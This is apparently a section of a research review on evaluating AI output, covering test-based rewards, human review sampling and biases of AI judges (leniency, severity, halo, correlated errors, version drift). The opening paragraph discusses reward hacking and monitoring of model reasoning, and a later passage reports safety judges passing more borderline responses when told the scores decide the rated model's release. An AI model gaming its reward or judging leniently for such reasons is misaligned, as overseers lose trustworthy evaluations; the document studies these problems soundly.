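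Software tests cover less, but they may be good enough to compare two finished models that were not trained on them. When the same tests serve as a training reward, they need hidden cases, a quality check and occasional human review. These precautions are sensible but not well proven. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* notes that researchers have not consistently tested hidden tests, restricted access or monitoring of a model's reasoning in realistic work.

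Countable measures don't capture much of what makes advice, humour or a financial analysis good, so evaluating them has to rely mainly on human judgement. For such work, countable features such as length are more useful as warning signs than as rewards. The National Research Council reports evidence that including countable results in an appraisal can draw attention away from work that is harder to count or takes longer to show benefits, such as developing one's staff.

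Human judgement is also vulnerable to strong optimisation, because a model can learn to satisfy raters who lack the time to check its work. It is most trustworthy as a check on a sample of responses that have already received a high reward. If 1% of the rewarded solutions involve cheating, a reviewer has to read about 300 at random for a 95% chance of having one in the sample, and still has to recognise the cheating.

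## Whether AI judges share the biases of human raters

People take a long time to read 300 solutions, so developers give much of the rating work to AI judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes these judges as cheaper and faster than human graders, and cites a finding that strong judges agreed with people's preferences in general chat more than 80% of the time. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for the more than 110,000 AI model calls in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), less than half a cent per call.

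Developers still need human ratings because reward models learn from them and AI judges are usually checked against them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of correct labels a developer needs by more than half.

### Leniency without a clear standard

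In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, three rating tasks with increasingly objective standards. In the first, it rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large US companies in the S&P 500. The prompt contained only the names of the executive and the company. On a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding), about 60% of the executives got a 3 and almost none got a 1.

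Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth of these executives, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. It put 0.2% in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next. When it rated five executives at once, the ratings spread out more, but it still put only 0.8% in the bottom fifth. The average rating rose because the ratings spread mostly toward the high grades.

The researchers suggest that the model learned this leniency from its training text, in which people seldom write harsh reviews of leaders, but they did not test this. A lack of information could explain why so many ratings were in the middle, but not why high grades far outnumbered low ones.

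In the second task, GPT-5-mini wrote 540 short applications for entry-level jobs, each at one of five quality levels that the researchers drew at random. A separate copy of the model rated them without being told the level. When it rated applications one at a time on the ordinary scale, it gave most of the worst ones a 2 or a 3. When it rated five at once and the prompt stated the distribution, about 20% of applications got each grade. Rating applications together lowered the average this time.

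Joint rating also improved accuracy. On the ordinary scale, the average gap between an application's rating and its intended level fell from 0.75 points to 0.51. With the stated distribution, it fell from 0.68 to 0.53. For groups of five, then, stating the distribution corrected the share of each grade but did not make individual grades more accurate. The intended levels are an uncertain standard because the same model wrote and rated the applications, and because the writing instructions for the second-best level called it the "second-worst quality tier", apparently by mistake.

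### Objective data and concern for the person rated

In the third task, GPT-5-mini rated workers from Kusterer and Sliwka's typing experiment, using the same information as the supervisors who had seen one page out of ten. For a given page score, the supervisors rated a worker 9.7 points higher when the rating set the worker's bonus. The bonus made no difference to the model's ratings. On average, the model's ratings were closer to the workers' true scores than the supervisors' ratings were, by 8.9 points without a bonus and 12.6 points with one.

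The model's ratings followed a simple rule almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page score

The model gave a worker who got 30% right on the page a rating of about 36, between the page score and the overall average of 42.5. This is close to the best possible way to combine one noisy result with a known average. But a spreadsheet could do it equally well, so the result doesn't show that the model would judge an essay accurately. The human raters were also a weak comparison, because rating every worker at the overall average would have been more accurate than their ratings.

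Even with this data, the model gave 56.5% of workers the middle grade when it used the ordinary five-point scale, which doesn't define how good "meets expectations" is. Leniency and crowding in the middle disappeared once the prompt included the share of workers that belonged in each grade.

What their scores will be used for may influence AI judges. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges check 1,520 responses for safety, with and without a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote them. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the share of responses a judge called unsafe fell or stayed the same when the sentence was included. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, was on borderline responses when the prompt said high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users.

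A wide release is a reason to be stricter, so the judges' leniency doesn't look like simple concern for the model. Any mention of consequences may shift borderline verdicts, though this is less likely in a numerical task like Rilke and Sliwka's. One judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search found no mention of the consequences. Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the consequences out of the prompt.

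Fatigue should not affect AI judges, and a judge that receives each response in a fresh prompt has no previous response to compare it with. Order effects can still occur when one prompt contains several questions. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models answered ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable models significantly less likely to choose answers that rated the comments as more hateful. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judges let more violations of a rule pass when it is presented within a full set of rules than when it is presented alone.

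### Differences in severity

Sunkavalli set out hypotheses in advance, then had 12 models from four companies score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each. On a scale up to 1,000, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3) to 189 below (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a difference of 219 points. Yet every model's scores had a correlation of between .47 and .56 with the human scores, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would hardly have noticed how much the models differed in severity.

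The human scores came from essay-correction websites that didn't identify the graders, so it is uncertain how harsh any one AI judge was, but the 219-point difference between judges doesn't depend on those scores. On a second set of 1,400 English essays, two trained graders differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the 11 AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally spread further than two people, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the judges' severity still varied roughly 8 to 15 times as much as the graders'.

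A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the work. For two of the four English essay topics, judges were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. A third topic showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

*Rating the Raters* compared nine models with people on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person did. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. The gap between models and people also varied by question. The models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their general readiness to flag would suggest, but mostly less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

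The models' severity also depended on whom a comment was about. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than each model's general severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Subtracting one number for a model's severity can't correct this, just as it can't correct the ratings of supervisors who react differently to particular employees.

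### Halo and famous names

Sunkavalli's planned test suggested that AI judges show at least as much halo as trained graders. But it compared the judges' scores on the Brazilian essays with human scores on the English essays, which were graded on different criteria. A later test used the same essays and criteria for both. It measured how strongly scores on separate criteria still correlated after allowing for the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity. On both topics, this correlation was weaker for the median judge than for either human grader. It was .19 for the judge and .36 and .47 for the graders on one topic, and .37 for the judge and .53 and .59 for the graders on the other. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the second test was devised only after the first result was known.

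A famous name can also influence an AI judge. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose between two business plans from an investor's viewpoint. The prompt named the investor Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk or an unknown person as a plan's backer. Compared with the unknown name, Thiel's name shifted the probability of choosing a plan by 12.7 percentage points and Musk's by 13.2. These figures come from 20 runs per name on a single pair of plans.

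Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but the model had to choose the plan that was more likely to succeed, and a rich and famous backer may well improve a plan's chances. *Prestige over merit* (2025) offers a cleaner test, in which AI reviewers judged identical research manuscripts. In every field, the manuscripts got lower quality scores when their authors came from less prestigious institutions.

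Prestige may influence AI judges less than it influences people. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models awarded 1.5 to 3.1 times as much compensation when the defendant was a prestigious company. Most showed a smaller effect than the human benchmark of about three times. Removing names is a simple remedy when identity has nothing to do with quality.

### The same error in every rating

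Individual raters' biases partly cancel out across thousands of contractors, but when one AI judge does all the rating, its biases affect every score, possibly across millions of responses. Repeating the scoring with the same judge doesn't correct them. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them very stable, but on most of the English topics they were still less accurate than a second trained grader's scores.

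Using a panel of different AI judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide how two sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their errors correlated at .39 on average. By the formula for raters who share working conditions, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Across three datasets the figure was 2.2 to 2.5, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people. On one dataset, about 9% of the judges' unanimous answers were wrong.

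The comparison with people puts the models at a slight disadvantage. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people make would be scored as right.

The best single judge in Kohli's study did about as well as the panel or better. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested judges on product information, found that the panel beat every individual judge, even though its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at .53 within a model family and .34 between families, so developers gain more from adding a judge from another family than from giving the same model a new prompt.

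A new version of a judge can change the standard for every rating at once. All five version changes in Sunkavalli's study shifted scores on the same Brazilian essays:

| Old version → new version | Change in average score (scale up to 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

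A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next would see scores fall by 133 points even if the essays were equally good. Developers can't always keep using the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

### Appraisal remedies for AI judges

Several of the remedies for human raters also help with AI judges. Sunkavalli corrected each judge's severity using 100 essays with human scores, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Ten essays were enough to reduce it to 167. But the correction left many individual scores wrong. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's uncorrected scores. The correction cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing on their human scores.

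Judging criteria one at a time, rather than all together, roughly halved halo in the six cheaper models that Sunkavalli tested, from a median of .31 to .16. This method may also change the scores. When Camuffo and colleagues had models rate a business on ten criteria, asking about each one separately shifted some of GPT-4o's scores by about 15 points out of 100. Developers therefore shouldn't mix scores from the two methods.

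Rescoring a fixed set of responses, which reveals drift in human raters, can also reveal changes between versions of an AI judge. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

AI judges also respond strongly to a written standard. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), loosening the threshold in the rubric changed 32% to 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, almost always from unsafe to safe. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that longer, more detailed prompts nearly always made judges stricter. Stricter judges aren't necessarily more accurate, so developers still have to check their verdicts.

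### What agreement with people proves

Researchers usually test an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its agreement with people is close to the average agreement between two people. Because this test measures resemblance to people, it can favour a judge that shares their biases.

In the earlier example, the raters' scores reflect 40% real quality, 12% a shared liking for long answers and 48% individual error. AI judge X measures quality perfectly. AI judge Y overrates long answers just as the raters do, but makes no other errors.

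| Rater | Correlation with one person | Correlation with the average of many people | Correlation with real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | .52 | .72 | .63 |
| Judge X | .63 | .88 | 1.00 |
| Judge Y | .72 | 1.00 | .88 |

A developer can't see the last column, and Judge Y looks better on the other two because it shares the human raters' bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that where people had no real preference and made up an answer, agreement with them is not evidence that a judge is good.

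The table also shows why it is misleading to compare a judge's correlation with averaged human ratings to the correlation between two people. Another person's ratings correlate at .72 with the average, but two people's ratings correlate at only .52 with each other. A judge that is no better than one more human rater can therefore appear to agree with people more than they agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with averaged human scores more than people agreed with one another, and gives averaging as the likely reason.

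A single correlation also doesn't show which cases a judge handles badly. For *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 17 small open models and eight people rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The two groups' estimates of overall quality correlated at .37, or at .69 when the researchers kept only the human experts and the larger models. The researchers called a case hard if its ratings strayed unusually far from what the Rasch model predicted. But how hard a case was for people correlated at only .15 with how hard it was for the AI models.

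The models had the most trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with the article. By this measure, 75% of consistency cases were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Unpredictable ratings aren't always wrong, but a developer with a limited budget for human review could have people check factual consistency first.

Developers should also check whether a judge favours particular models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge scored people's work higher than human raters did, by 0.33 points when the work was produced with GPT models and by 0.16 points when it was produced with Claude models. A company that used this judge to compare the two would give GPT a small unearned advantage.

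Developers can test AI judges, like human raters, with planted errors and altered copies of answers, without treating people's preferences as the truth. Humour and warmth have no correct answer to test against, so agreement with a broad range of people remains the best available test for them.
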